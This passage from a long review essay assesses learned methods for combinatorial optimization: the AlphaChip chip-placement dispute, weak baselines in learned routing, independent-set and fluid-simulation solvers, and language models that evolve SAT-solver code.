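| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 | 1,387 | −820 | 36 minutes |
| Cadence's placer | 1.541 | 23.3 | 1,343 | −225 | 65 minutes |
| Human designers | 1.614 | 24.6 | 1,354 | −193 | under 12 hours |

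Cadence's placer produced shorter routed wires than AlphaChip in all nine cases, by roughly 9 to 34 percent. Cadence's software also finished every layout, including AlphaChip's, which may have favoured its own placer. That possible bias cannot explain why the human designers beat AlphaChip on the finished-chip measurements in five of the six BlackParrot and MemPool Group cases.

AlphaChip was also expensive to run. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, its MemPool Group run would cost about $3,700, compared with $33 for annealing. Its layouts in this comparison were not better than annealing's, though a better layout could easily repay the extra cost on a chip made in large numbers.

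According to a 2024 addendum in *Nature*, AlphaChip has placed production blocks with more than 500 macros. To test this scale, the San Diego team joined four copies of Google's Ariane into a 532-macro chip. Training from scratch failed, but the pre-trained policy reached a proxy cost of 0.707 after 189 hours. Annealing reached a lower cost, 0.693, in 10 hours. However, a chip made of four identical parts is an artificial test, and the results are weak evidence of how either method would handle a real block of that size.

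### How well the proxy cost predicts a finished chip

In the MemPool Group table, the human designers have the highest proxy cost but the best timing, while AlphaChip has the lowest proxy cost but the longest wires. The policy reduced the proxy cost, as it was trained to do, but proxy cost was a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality.

To measure this more systematically, Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of Ariane that Google's code had produced and compared their proxy costs with the finished chips. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of layouts and checks whether both measures prefer the same one:

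$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total negative slack, where 1 means that two measures always agree and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. If there are no ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires in 70 percent of pairs of layouts and better total negative slack in only about 55 percent.

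Goldie and colleagues point out that the similar 2023 study found a weak but positive correlation. Both studies also left out layouts with a high proxy cost, which tends to make a correlation look weaker. The proxy may still help designers reject bad layouts, but it hardly helps them choose the best of several good ones.

Part of the problem may be that the proxy penalizes congestion that the routing software can handle. AlphaChip's layouts of the large chips had less estimated congestion than the human ones, but the software routed both with few or no rule violations.

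This weakness also limits what the annealer's results show. Both methods minimize the same formula, so annealing's lower proxy cost shows that it optimizes better, not that it designs better chips. The comparisons with human designers and Cadence's placer are stronger evidence about chip quality.

### Markov's other criticisms

Markov argues that the *Nature* paper left out too much for anyone to judge its claims. It omitted the number and sizes of the macros in the TPU blocks, as well as the human designers' experience and how long they worked. The six-hour running time excluded pre-training. In the comparison, RePlAce was run on a circuit with the standard cells already clustered, although it is meant to place them individually. The paper also claimed better timing from a method whose objective does not include timing, without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

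The San Diego team's work supports several of these points. The team had to reconstruct two parts of Google's software that were available only as compiled programs, and found that the code and the paper described the circuit's connections differently. The paper also gave the density and congestion terms weights of 0.01 instead of 0.5. But annealing beat Google's code on two IBM circuits with every set of weights the team tried, including the one from *Nature*.

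Markov also suggests that test data may have leaked into the training data, since Google has not released enough information to rule it out. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and object that he offers no evidence of it. The missing information is not evidence of leakage, but it means readers have to take the developers' word for how different the training and test blocks were.

They also reject the comparison with Cadence's placer, saying that commercial software released years after their method might have built on it. The San Diego team responded by testing the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of the placer on the 7-nanometre Ariane. All three gave similar results and produced shorter wires than AlphaChip. The 2019 version came out before Google first described the method publicly in April 2020, so it is very unlikely to have copied it.

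### Conflicts of interest

Goldie and colleagues say that Markov presented "Stronger Baselines" as independent evidence without disclosing that he had helped write it. They also say he concealed his job at Synopsys, which sells competing chip-design software. The April 2024 version of *The False Dawn* does name Synopsys in his biography.

Andrew Kahng, the senior member of the San Diego team, helped create RePlAce, which Google claimed to have beaten. Markov discloses that Kahng supervised his doctorate and reviewed the Google paper for *Nature*. The commentary that accompanied the paper in *Nature* was later retracted by its author.

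Google has more at stake than any of the critics. Its developers are defending their own work, and the company uses the method in its chips, declined to publish the critical paper and dismissed a researcher who disputed the results. These interests matter less for the public chip designs, because the San Diego team published its code, data and scripts. Anyone with the Cadence software can rerun the tests, and outside researchers have reproduced the annealing results.

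### Nature's review and the lawsuit

*Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal concluded in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, it published an addendum and removed the note. The journal therefore stands by the paper, but its review did not make the TPU blocks public, and the tests with the pre-trained policy came after the review.

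The researcher Google dismissed in 2022 had alleged fraud in the work. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower law, and Markov reports that the case moved ahead in August 2023. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator as saying that the researcher suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. A court could decide whether Google was entitled to dismiss him without deciding how good the layouts were.

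### Production use and the unreleased TPU blocks

Goldie and colleagues list the Google chips that contain AlphaChip layouts:

| Date | Chip | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
| October 2022 | Trillium (TPU) | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion (general-purpose processor) | 7 |

They say that AlphaChip placed a larger share of the blocks in each new TPU and beat human experts by a growing margin. They also report that a senior executive at the chipmaker MediaTek said in September 2024 that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips.

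Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts to support its research. That seems unlikely, given how much money depends on the company's TPUs. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method after it began beating human designers. The production record is good evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show how much better they were than the alternatives, because Google has not published the competing layouts.

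Accounts of what happened inside Google contradict each other. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks, in which their method beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. They say licence terms prevent them from publishing the comparison. According to Markov, the lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper.

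Both the public tests and Google's account could be accurate. A policy trained on TPU blocks may do much better on the next TPU than on an unrelated processor, just as a branching network trained on auctions suits other auctions. Markov cites a follow-up paper by Google researchers in which pre-training on earlier versions of the same design improved the layouts somewhat, while pre-training on varied blocks only saved time. A company that revises the same chip every year could benefit from pre-training on its earlier versions. Outsiders would need several generations of TPU blocks, and the human and commercial layouts for each, to test this.

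The evidence from public chips is much clearer. Even with Google's own pre-trained policy and longer training than Google recommends, AlphaChip usually produces longer wirelength than a well-built annealer, and it trails commercial software by a wider margin. It also uses far more computing power. Another team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results before the code came out, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction from outside the company as of November 2025.

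### Open contests and other uses of learning

A 2023 macro placement contest at a workshop on machine learning in chip design attracted 19 teams. According to Markov, the top six teams used analytical methods without machine learning. Google did not enter. The scoring penalized placement runs longer than ten minutes, which would have put a method like AlphaChip at a large disadvantage.

Statistical methods may be more useful inside an analytical placer. An abstract in SIGDA's *2025 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) Table of Content* (2025) describes a way to estimate how densely a placer should pack the cells. With this method added, an academic placer that runs on a graphics processor reportedly matched or exceeded commercial tools in quality and used 5 percent less wire than leading academic placers. As in most successful uses of learning in solvers, the engineered method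 still produces the solution.

In 2026, the chip-software company Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading held an open competition with a top prize of $20,000. The rules in *macro place challenge 2026* (2026) allowed any approach, including reinforcement learning, and up to an hour per circuit on a machine with one graphics processor. The organizers ranked entries by average proxy cost on the same 17 IBM circuits the San Diego team had used in 2023.

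By early June, 73 of the listed entries had scored better than RePlAce's 1.458, although many of these scores were still self-reported. Klein-4 led the list with 0.985. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, Naveen Venkat reports that his own team, which was not on the list, took a verified first place with a score of 0.951, 35 percent below RePlAce's.

Archgen's program was a search. It generated several starting layouts, some of them with an analytical placer, and kept the most promising. It then moved macros and clusters one at a time and accepted a move only if the exact proxy cost fell. In the logged runs, the program used graphics processors to try 11.7 million moves and kept about 2 percent of them. Venkat does not describe a neural network choosing the moves. The team automated part of its research with a loop that tested each change to the program on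 all the circuits and kept it only if the overall result improved.

The size of the improvement shows how much room RePlAce had left on the proxy cost, but RePlAce was a weak baseline because it was not designed to minimize that measure. The annealing baseline was also weak. Partcl and Hudson River Trading credit their figures to the updated San Diego study, but the numbers match those from 2023, before the team strengthened its annealer. Entrants could also develop their programs on the circuits used for the ranking.

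The organizers included a second stage to account for the gap between the proxy cost and real chips. The seven entries with the lowest proxy costs advance to this stage, where open-source design software completes several 45-nanometre chip designs, including at least one that the entrants have not seen. The grand prize depends on timing and area in the finished designs. An entry cannot win it if its timing on any chip is worse than that of both annealing and RePlAce.

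## Weak baselines and unfair comparisons

The 2026 chip placement contest compared its entries with an annealer that researchers had already improved. A comparison like this can make a new method look better than it is, even without dishonesty, because newcomers to a field often lack the expertise to run the older software well. The best-documented cases come from route planning, graph problems and fluid simulation.

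### How a tenfold speedup disappears

In an invented example, a paper reports that a neural network plans a delivery route in 10 seconds, while an established solver takes 100. The table shows how the comparison changes with each correction.

| Correction | Solver (seconds) | Network (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop the solver once its route is as good as the network's | 60 | 10 | 6 |
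| Use the solver's current version with every feature on | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Tune its settings on the network's training routes | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Run it on hardware of equal cost | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Test on real routes | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| Include the route types that the paper left out | 15 | 15 | 1 |

The solver spent its last 40 seconds improving a route that was already as good as the network's. The researchers used a ten-year-old version of the solver and switched off its preprocessing. The network trained on thousands of routes of one type, while the solver used default settings meant for all types. The network ran on a graphics processor and the solver on one processor core, although eight cores would have cost about the same.

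The last two corrections slow the network instead. Its test routes came from the same random generator as its training routes, whereas real customers cluster in towns. The researchers also tried several types of route but reported only the one on which the network did best. Each correction reduces the speedup by at most half, but together they eliminate it.

Training takes time too. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend reporting how many problems a user must solve before a learned method repays its cost. If the engineered baseline takes $t_B$ seconds per problem and the learned method is $s$ times as fast, their formula gives

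$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)},$$

where the two costs are the time spent on generating data and on training. Suppose the route network needed 100 hours for both. At a speedup of 1.5 it saves 5 seconds per route, so it breaks even after 72,000 routes, or about two years for a company that plans 100 a day. At a speedup of 1 it never does.

### Building a tour one city at a time

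*Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common learned solvers for the travelling salesman problem, which build the round trip, or tour, one city at a time, in visiting order. A network converts each city's coordinates into a longer list of numbers. Its layers combine these lists with the route so far and give every unvisited city a probability of coming next. If A and B are already on the tour, the network might give C a probability of 0.7, D 0.2 and E 0.1. The program moves to C and runs the network again to choose between D and E. After the last city, it returns to the start.

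Luo and colleagues trained 12 such networks, each on more than 60 million random problems with 100 cities. Doubling a network's size by adding layers roughly halved the excess length of its tours, while widening the layers helped much less. So these networks are still improving, at least on problems like those they were trained on.

The hand-engineered solvers that learned methods compete with on the traveling salesman problem are Concorde and LKH. Concorde is an exact solver that combines branch and bound with cutting planes designed for this problem. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) calls it the gold standard among exact solvers. Concorde can prove that a tour is the shortest for some problems with tens of thousands of cities, but its running time can grow exponentially, which makes it impractical for larger ones.

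LKH, which Keld Helsgaun developed from an older method by Lin and Kernighan, improves a complete tour by exchanging edges but does not prove that the result is optimal. Take four cities at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high. A tour that uses both diagonals and the two short sides has length $5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16$. Replacing the diagonals with the long sides cuts it to 14. LKH searches for longer chains of such exchanges, including some whose first step makes the tour worse. LKH-3, the 2017 version, is the usual baseline for learned solvers.

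### Random cities and real ones

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same learned solvers in two ways, first on the field's usual problems, where cities are placed uniformly at random. On the 100-city problems, a network called ICAM took 45 seconds and the hand-engineered solver LKH-3 took 11 minutes, and ICAM's tours were only 0.15 percent longer. On the 1,000-city problems, ICAM took 3.9 minutes and LKH-3 took 5.7, and ICAM's tours were 1.6 percent longer.

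The second test used 228 public problems with up to 100,000 cities, including problems based on real towns and on drilling or wiring circuits. Each learned solver used the same trained network on all of them. LKH-3 could run for up to a third of a second per city, and the times below show how long it took to find its best tour. The gap is how much longer a solver's tours were, on average, than the best known tours.

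| Method | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.3%, 0.01 s | 26.7%, 0.3 s | 25.0%, 23 s |
| Random insertion | 10.6%, under 0.01 s | 15.3%, 0.05 s | 16.4%, 9 s |
| LEHD (network) | 4.9%, 1 s | 20.1%, 68 s | 49.4%, 1,386 s |
| L2R (network) | 5.9%, 1.6 s | 9.2%, 16 s | 8.5%, 153 s |
| DRHG (network) | 0.10%, 770 s | 1.46%, 2,858 s | 4.46%, 3,004 s |
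| LKH-3 | 0.00%, 9 s | 0.01%, 600 s | 0.05%, 10,800 s |

The learned solver LEHD produced tours 3.1 percent longer than optimal on problems with 1,000 randomly placed cities. On medium-sized public problems, its tours were worse than those from random insertion, which picks cities at random and puts each one where it lengthens the tour least. Random insertion takes a twentieth of a second. LEHD also solved only 11 of the 50 largest problems, and its average for that group covers only those 11.

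DRHG, which repeatedly takes apart a section of a finished tour and rebuilds it, came close to LKH-3 on small problems but took more than 80 times as long. L2R has the best case for practical use because, on the largest problems, it produced a tolerable tour in two and a half minutes, while LKH-3 took three hours to reach its best. But Ba and colleagues do not report how good LKH-3's tour was after two and a half minutes, and they did not test a quick tour followed by simple edge exchanges, which is the natural competitor at that speed.

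The new test is also flawed. GenSCO, a network that had come within 0.03 percent of LKH-3 on problems with 1,000 random cities, produced tours 35 percent too long on medium-sized public problems. But Ba and colleagues had switched off the edge exchanges that GenSCO normally applies at the end, so the drop doesn't reflect the unfamiliar cities alone.

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 learning-based methods on eight kinds of problem, with up to an hour per problem. One method, LEHD, builds tours for the traveling salesman problem. Its gap to the best known solution rose from 0.72 percent on a standard random test to 10 percent on the benchmark's easier public problems and 77 percent on the harder ones, which had up to 10 million cities. The 77 percent counts each failure as a gap of 100 percent. On the largest problem, LEHD would have needed 10 million runs of its network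 to build one tour, and it returned nothing within the hour.

### Old rivals and badly chosen settings

Even LKH-3 can be a weak baseline if nobody tunes it. When Ba and colleagues changed one setting, the length of its opening phase, its average gap on the largest problems fell from 0.08 to 0.05 percent, and it took about three-quarters as long to run.

In vehicle routing, where several vehicles have limited capacity, many papers on learned solvers compare their results with those of a program called HGS. HGS is excellent on small problems, but on six problems with more than 10,000 customers, Ba and colleagues measured a gap of 7.9 percent for HGS and 1.6 percent for AILS-II, a newer engineered program with the same time limit. Researchers who develop routing heuristics have moved on from HGS for large problems, but machine-learning papers rarely use AILS-II.

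In one of the successes that Feng and colleagues report, a program written by a language model beat HGS on vehicle routing problems with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, the range where HGS is weak. The result is impressive for automatically written code, but it doesn't show that the program would beat AILS-II.

### What the network contributes

Some solvers use a network only to mark promising edges. The network gives every pair of cities a score, and a hand-written search, which improves a tour by exchanging edges, tries the high-scoring pairs first. Researchers call the table of scores a heatmap. In *Position*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the network with a formula that uses only the distance $d_{ij}$ between two cities:

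$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The formula's only parameter, $\tau$, controls how strongly it prefers short edges. With $\tau = 0.01$ and three other cities at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the scores are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Xia and colleagues chose $\tau$ by trying a range of values on training problems. Their formula led to better tours than most of the learned heatmaps and took less time to compute. It roughly matched the best learned heatmap, which came from DIFUSCO, a system that needs thousands of solved problems for training.

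Xia and colleagues also compared the guided search with LKH-3. Earlier papers had avoided this comparison because their solvers were written in Python for graphics processors, while LKH-3 is in C++ for ordinary ones. The guided search also runs in C++ on an ordinary processor, so that excuse didn't apply. With equal time on the same hardware, LKH-3 was clearly better, whichever parameters the researchers chose for the search. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) proposes scores that need no tuning, based on how often optimal tours link a city to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. It also finds that the search's settings are critical to the results.

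*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) tried an even simpler substitute. The paper studied a well-known 2018 solver for maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest group of points in which no two are connected. The solver's neural network estimates how likely each point is to belong to the group. A tree search then adds the most likely points first, excludes their neighbours and keeps a queue of unfinished groups to return to.

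The solver also borrows two techniques from KaMIS, an engineered program for this problem. The first is a set of reduction rules that decide in advance whether easy points belong in the group. For example, a point with only one connection can always join, because swapping its neighbour for it never makes the group smaller. The second is local search, which improves the finished group by exchanging points.

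Böther and colleagues rewrote the solver and replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The table shows the average size of the groups the solver found with reduction and local search switched on.

| Test set | Trained network | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Converted SAT formulas | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| Hard vertex cover problems | 44.35 | 44.58 |
| DIMACS challenge graphs | 76.49 | 76.51 |
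| Protein networks | 1,002.67 | 1,002.79 |

The random version included two further improvements to the search, so its tiny lead means little. But the network made no useful difference even in the first row, where the formulas were like the converted SAT formulas it had trained on. When Böther and colleagues switched off reduction and local search, the solver with the trained network found an answer for only 2 of the 500 formulas. KaMIS alone was faster than the combined system and about as good.

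The same experiment gave a different result for Learning What to Defer, a solver trained by reinforcement learning. Random numbers made its groups noticeably smaller, so its network had learned something useful. The solver took an average of 4 seconds to find its best solutions for the DIMACS graphs, while KaMIS took 121 seconds. Its solutions were close to optimal on most test sets.

### A graph network against a greedy rule

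In 2022, Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a graph neural network matched or beat existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables. On independent set problems, they compared it with only one older algorithm, whose running time grew almost as fast as the cube of the number of nodes.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran a much simpler method on the same kind of graph. This greedy method repeatedly selects the point with the fewest connections and deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. On five points connected in a row, it starts at an end and finds the largest possible group, which is the first, third and fifth points. Starting with the second point would give a group of only two.

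When every point had five connections, the greedy rule's groups were 6 percent larger than the network's. On graphs with a million points, the rule, running on a laptop, was more than 10,000 times as fast as the network. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed the rule as a minimum that any new method should beat, and pointed out that simulated annealing does better than the greedy rule. They also argued that these graphs are easy, and that hard tests should give each point more than 16 connections.

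In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that sparse random graphs favour greedy rules and don't represent the range of problems their method can solve. They had also tested it on the maximum cut problem, where it was typically within about 1 percent of the best results. After they switched to a different kind of network and increased the penalty for choosing connected points, their method matched the greedy rule on graphs with three connections per point but still did slightly worse on graphs with five.

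They also replaced a final check that had accounted for much of the running time. With $n$ points, the network's running time now grew as $n^{0.8}$, compared with $n^{1.15}$ for the greedy rule. Even with this slower growth, the network could remain slower than the greedy rule until $n$ is very large. If the network still took 100 times as long at a million points, it would catch up at about 500 billion.

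The reply therefore weakens the criticism of graph networks in general but doesn't justify the original comparison. The paper had left out a rule that can be described in one sentence, and the network needed further work to match that rule even on the easier graphs.

Schuetz and colleagues expected networks to have a larger advantage on dense graphs, where greedy rules are weaker. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, found the opposite with a range of newer learned solvers. Where training was feasible, they trained each solver on 4,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs from the same generator. The learned solvers had powerful graphics processors and up to 96 hours for training, while KaMIS had one processor thread and up to 24 hours. The table gives average group sizes on graphs with 1,000 points.

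| Method | 10 connections per point | 100 connections per point |
|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | 316.1 | 66.6 |
| Learning What to Defer | 311.3 | 63.9 |
| Greedy rule | 303.3 | 60.6 |
| LTFT (network) | 297.0 | 60.9 |
| DIFUSCO (network) | 303.9 | 55.4 |

Learning What to Defer was within 2 percent of KaMIS on the sparse graphs and about 4 percent behind on the dense ones. LTFT did about as well as the greedy rule, and Wu and colleagues found from the order in which it chose points that it behaved much like that rule. These results compare solution quality, so Learning What to Defer may still be the better choice for someone who needs an answer in seconds.

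### Papers on fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim, two physicists at Princeton, measured how common weak baselines are in research that uses neural networks to solve partial differential equations. These equations describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change in space and time, and engineers solve them to simulate air, water and plasma. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate but slower answer. Many papers claim that neural networks are faster than standard solvers.

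The review covers papers available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy such as the number of steps, with a standard solver's. McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of 258 researchers and every paper that cited either of two key articles. Of the 358 candidates they examined, 82 met the criteria. They excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular method already known to be much slower than standard solvers on these problems.

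Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed that machine learning was better. To count as fair, a comparison had to match the two methods on accuracy or running time, and it had to use a standard solver that was efficient for that equation. A paper that timed a network against the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data failed the first requirement, because the solver could have used a coarser grid.

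By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers, or 79 percent, used a weak baseline. Two more probably did, and the 14 that made fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Deciding whether a solver is efficient takes judgement, so McGreivy and Hakim sent their assessments to the papers' authors. They received 15 replies, six of them expressing disagreement, and changed six of the 76 entries.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard solver now beat the network. One paper had reported a two- to threefold speedup on a simple equation, but a standard direct method was about 1,000 times as fast as the network. In the most-cited paper, the speedup fell from up to 1,000 to 7, with the network running on a graphics processor and the standard solver on a laptop. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems,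 so the ten cases do not show how often a stronger baseline would win across the field.

The review also looked for signs that negative results were going unreported. Of 232 abstracts from the wider field that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive ones, 12 reported both kinds and none reported only negative ones. For a more direct test, McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on physics-informed networks whose authors almost certainly knew that their method was slower. Only 5 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

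Part of that contrast comes from how the papers were selected, since a paper had to compare speeds to be among the 76. But only 7 of the 60 papers on the slower method compared its speed with standard solvers anywhere in the text, so readers of that literature would have had trouble learning about the method's main practical weakness.

McGreivy and Hakim blame incentives more than bad faith. Researchers make many choices about equations, settings and measures, often after seeing some results, and journals and conferences reward success. The 79 percent figure applies only to fluid simulation. Nobody has published a similar count for fields where solvers compete, though the routing and graph cases have the same faults.

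### The case for the learned solvers

Public benchmarks can favour engineered solvers too. Developers have had decades to study the standard travelling salesman problems, and SAT developers tune their solvers on old competition formulas. Sometimes the reference solutions also come from the engineered solvers. Where no good reference solution existed, Feng and colleagues ran the leading engineered solver for up to two hours and used its result. A near-zero gap on these problems may therefore overstate how well the solver would do on new ones.

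A delivery company that plans similar routes every day can ignore a network's failures on circuit-board problems. Ba and colleagues attribute the poor results on public problems mainly to narrow training data, and suggest that a little further training could adapt a network to a user's own problems. A test on one family of problems, like the tests of learned branching rules, can be enough for such a user, as long as the paper doesn't claim more.

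A learned solver specialized for one family of problems still needs a good baseline, because an engineered solver can also be tuned on past routes. No delivery company serves cities scattered evenly at random. Wu and colleagues' learned solvers lost to KaMIS even on graphs from the generator that produced their training data, so narrow training data can't explain those results.

Researchers may also want to know whether a network improves a particular algorithm, and for that the baseline should be the algorithm without the network. Feng and colleagues compared DIFUSCO with the edge-exchange method it builds on and found that the network cut the gap from 20 to 4 percent. On facility-location problems, a learned branching rule cut SCIP's gap from 6.5 to 3.2 percent. But LKH-3 had a gap of 0.03 percent on the same tours, and Gurobi had a gap of zero on the same facility problems, so a user had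 no reason to choose either learned system.

A few studies do report wins over strong baselines. *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes a version of simulated annealing that uses a learned model to help propose changes. This method beat leading solvers at finding the lowest-energy arrangement of 1,000 or more interacting magnets, a hard problem from physics. The tests used comparable implementations and measured actual running time. The result covers one family of problems, but it shows that a learned method can win under fairer conditions than most papers provide.

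### What a fair test contains

A reader can check most of the following points in a paper without rerunning anything.

- **Baseline.** The engineered solver is the one that its own specialists currently consider best for problems of that type and size. It runs in its latest version with every feature on, after tuning on the problems that the learned method trained on. Ideally, its developers have checked the settings.
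- **Quality and time.** A graph shows how good each method's solution is after one second, ten seconds, a minute and so on. A single pair of running times can hide a difference in accuracy.
- **Hardware.** Both methods use the same machine or machines of similar cost. McGreivy and Hakim accept that the right choice depends on the user, but they ask researchers to justify it.
- **Training.** The paper states the cost of data and training and the number of problems needed to recover it.
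- **Test problems.** Some come from the family that the intended user cares about, and others from outside the training generator. Problems collected after both methods were finished are best, because nobody can have tuned for them.
- **Substitutes for the network.** The researchers replace its output with random numbers, and then with a simple rule such as distance, and report how much worse the results become.
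- **Complete results.** The paper includes every problem type that the researchers tried, counts failures and repeats runs with different random seeds.

Outsiders can rarely verify the last point, because they don't know which experiments a paper leaves out. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the experiments begin and agrees to publish the results whichever method wins.

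## Language models that rewrite solver code

When a language model edits a solver's source code, the model runs only during development. The edited solver runs on the same processor as its rivals, so the comparison isn't between a graphics processor and a single core. In 2025, a solver edited by language models won the main track of the SAT Competition.

### The code evolution loop

Researchers call this cycle of edits and tests code evolution. On a SAT solver, it works like this:

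1. People supply a working solver (the seed), a set of formulas and a score such as PAR-2.
2. The model reads part of the code, often with the scores of earlier versions, and proposes an edit.
3. A compiler builds the new version. If that fails, the model sees the error message and tries to repair the code.
4. A test program runs the new version on formulas with known answers. It checks every reported solution, and a separate proof checker examines every proof of unsatisfiability.
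5. If the answers are right, the solver runs on the benchmark formulas and receives a score.
6. The loop keeps the new version if it beats the current best and discards it otherwise. The next edit starts from whichever version survived.

Without the fourth step, a solver could get an excellent score by answering "no solution" immediately. The loop resembles algorithm configuration, which can adjust how often a solver restarts, but a language model can also change what happens at a restart.

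The researchers behind *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* give an example of such a change. In their small solver, a restart originally undid every guess. The new function uses the clause ratings from Glucose, where a higher number means a less useful clause. If $r$ is the average rating of recent clauses, the function updates two running averages at each restart:

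$$\text{fast} \leftarrow 0.9\,\text{fast} + 0.1\,r, \qquad \text{slow} \leftarrow 0.99\,\text{slow} + 0.01\,r.$$

Suppose the solver has made 40 guesses and the slow average is 5. If the fast average is 6.5, recent clauses are much worse than usual, and the ratio of 1.3 is above the threshold of 1.2, so the solver undoes all 40 guesses. If the fast average is 5.5, the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, and the solver keeps 20 guesses. If it is 4.5, the solver undoes only the last guess. Existing solvers already compared recent ratings with a longer average to time restarts. The model's code used the comparison to set how far back to go.

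The function also shows why people should read such code before relying on it. According to the model's comment on the middle case, the solver keeps some learned clauses, but the line below it keeps guesses. The researchers warn that nobody can explain the constants, such as 1.2. They also found that the way the function stores its averages would cause trouble if several solvers ran in one process.

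### AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, searched for faster code without a language model. It used reinforcement learning to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, and was rewarded for correct output and speed. In one case, the existing code computed the smallest of three numbers, $A$, $B$ and $C$, after ensuring that $B \le C$. AlphaDev saved an instruction by computing only the smaller of $A$ and $B$, which gives the same result.

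LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the new routines for sorting three, four and five numbers, which sorts of longer lists call many times. Google DeepMind reported that they were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists and about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

FunSearch, from later the same year, used a language model to write a short function inside a fixed program and an automatic evaluator to score each attempt. Its best-known result, in pure mathematics, was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three of the points on a line. The largest set known before had 496. FunSearch also found new rules for packing items into bins, but its developers did not report that any of its programs had been deployed.

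AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* reports that it can edit a complete file of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from a model. One of its programs is a short rule that assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity. The evolved inlining rules for LLVM were also produced with AlphaEvolve.

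The sorting routines and the job-assignment rule are short and run extremely often. A SAT solver is harder to rewrite because it has tens of thousands of lines of code, and testing it on a single formula can take more than an hour.

### AutoSAT and AutoModSAT

In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues first asked language models to write a complete CDCL solver. The results were too simple to compete, mainly because the models could handle only a limited amount of text at once. The team then gave the models EasySAT, a working solver only hundreds of lines long, and had them rewrite its heuristics. AutoSAT can run on far fewer model requests than FunSearch, which maintains several populations of programs, because it keeps a single current version and replaces it when an edit does better.

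The edited solvers beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned settings, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas. They beat Kissat, including its tuned versions, on 4. Kissat is much stronger than MiniSat, and four wins against it are surprising for a program that started out so small.

Several of the same researchers built AutoModSAT, the system with the restart function above. It starts from ModSAT, a version of MiniSat with one extra technique, reorganized so that a model can change one function without breaking others. The model can edit seven functions. For each family of formulas, the system tests edits to each function on half of the formulas and typically keeps about four functions that look promising. The main search then makes 50 requests to the model DeepSeek-V3. The table gives PAR-2 scores in seconds (lower is better) for five of the 11 families.

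| Family | ModSAT | ModSAT, tuned settings | Kissat, tuned settings | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 7,149 | 6,879 | 6,303 | 1,178 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | 581 | 228 | 295 | 133 |
| Social golfer | 7,883 | 7,691 | 7,499 | 7,254 |
| Argumentation (2024) | 2,738 | 1,403 | 170 | 233 |
| Zamkeller | 3,473 | 2,861 | 488 | 2,053 |

AutoModSAT had the best score on eight of the 11 families, and tuned Kissat won the other three. The most striking result was on register allocation, where AutoModSAT solved 18 of the 20 formulas and tuned Kissat solved about eight.

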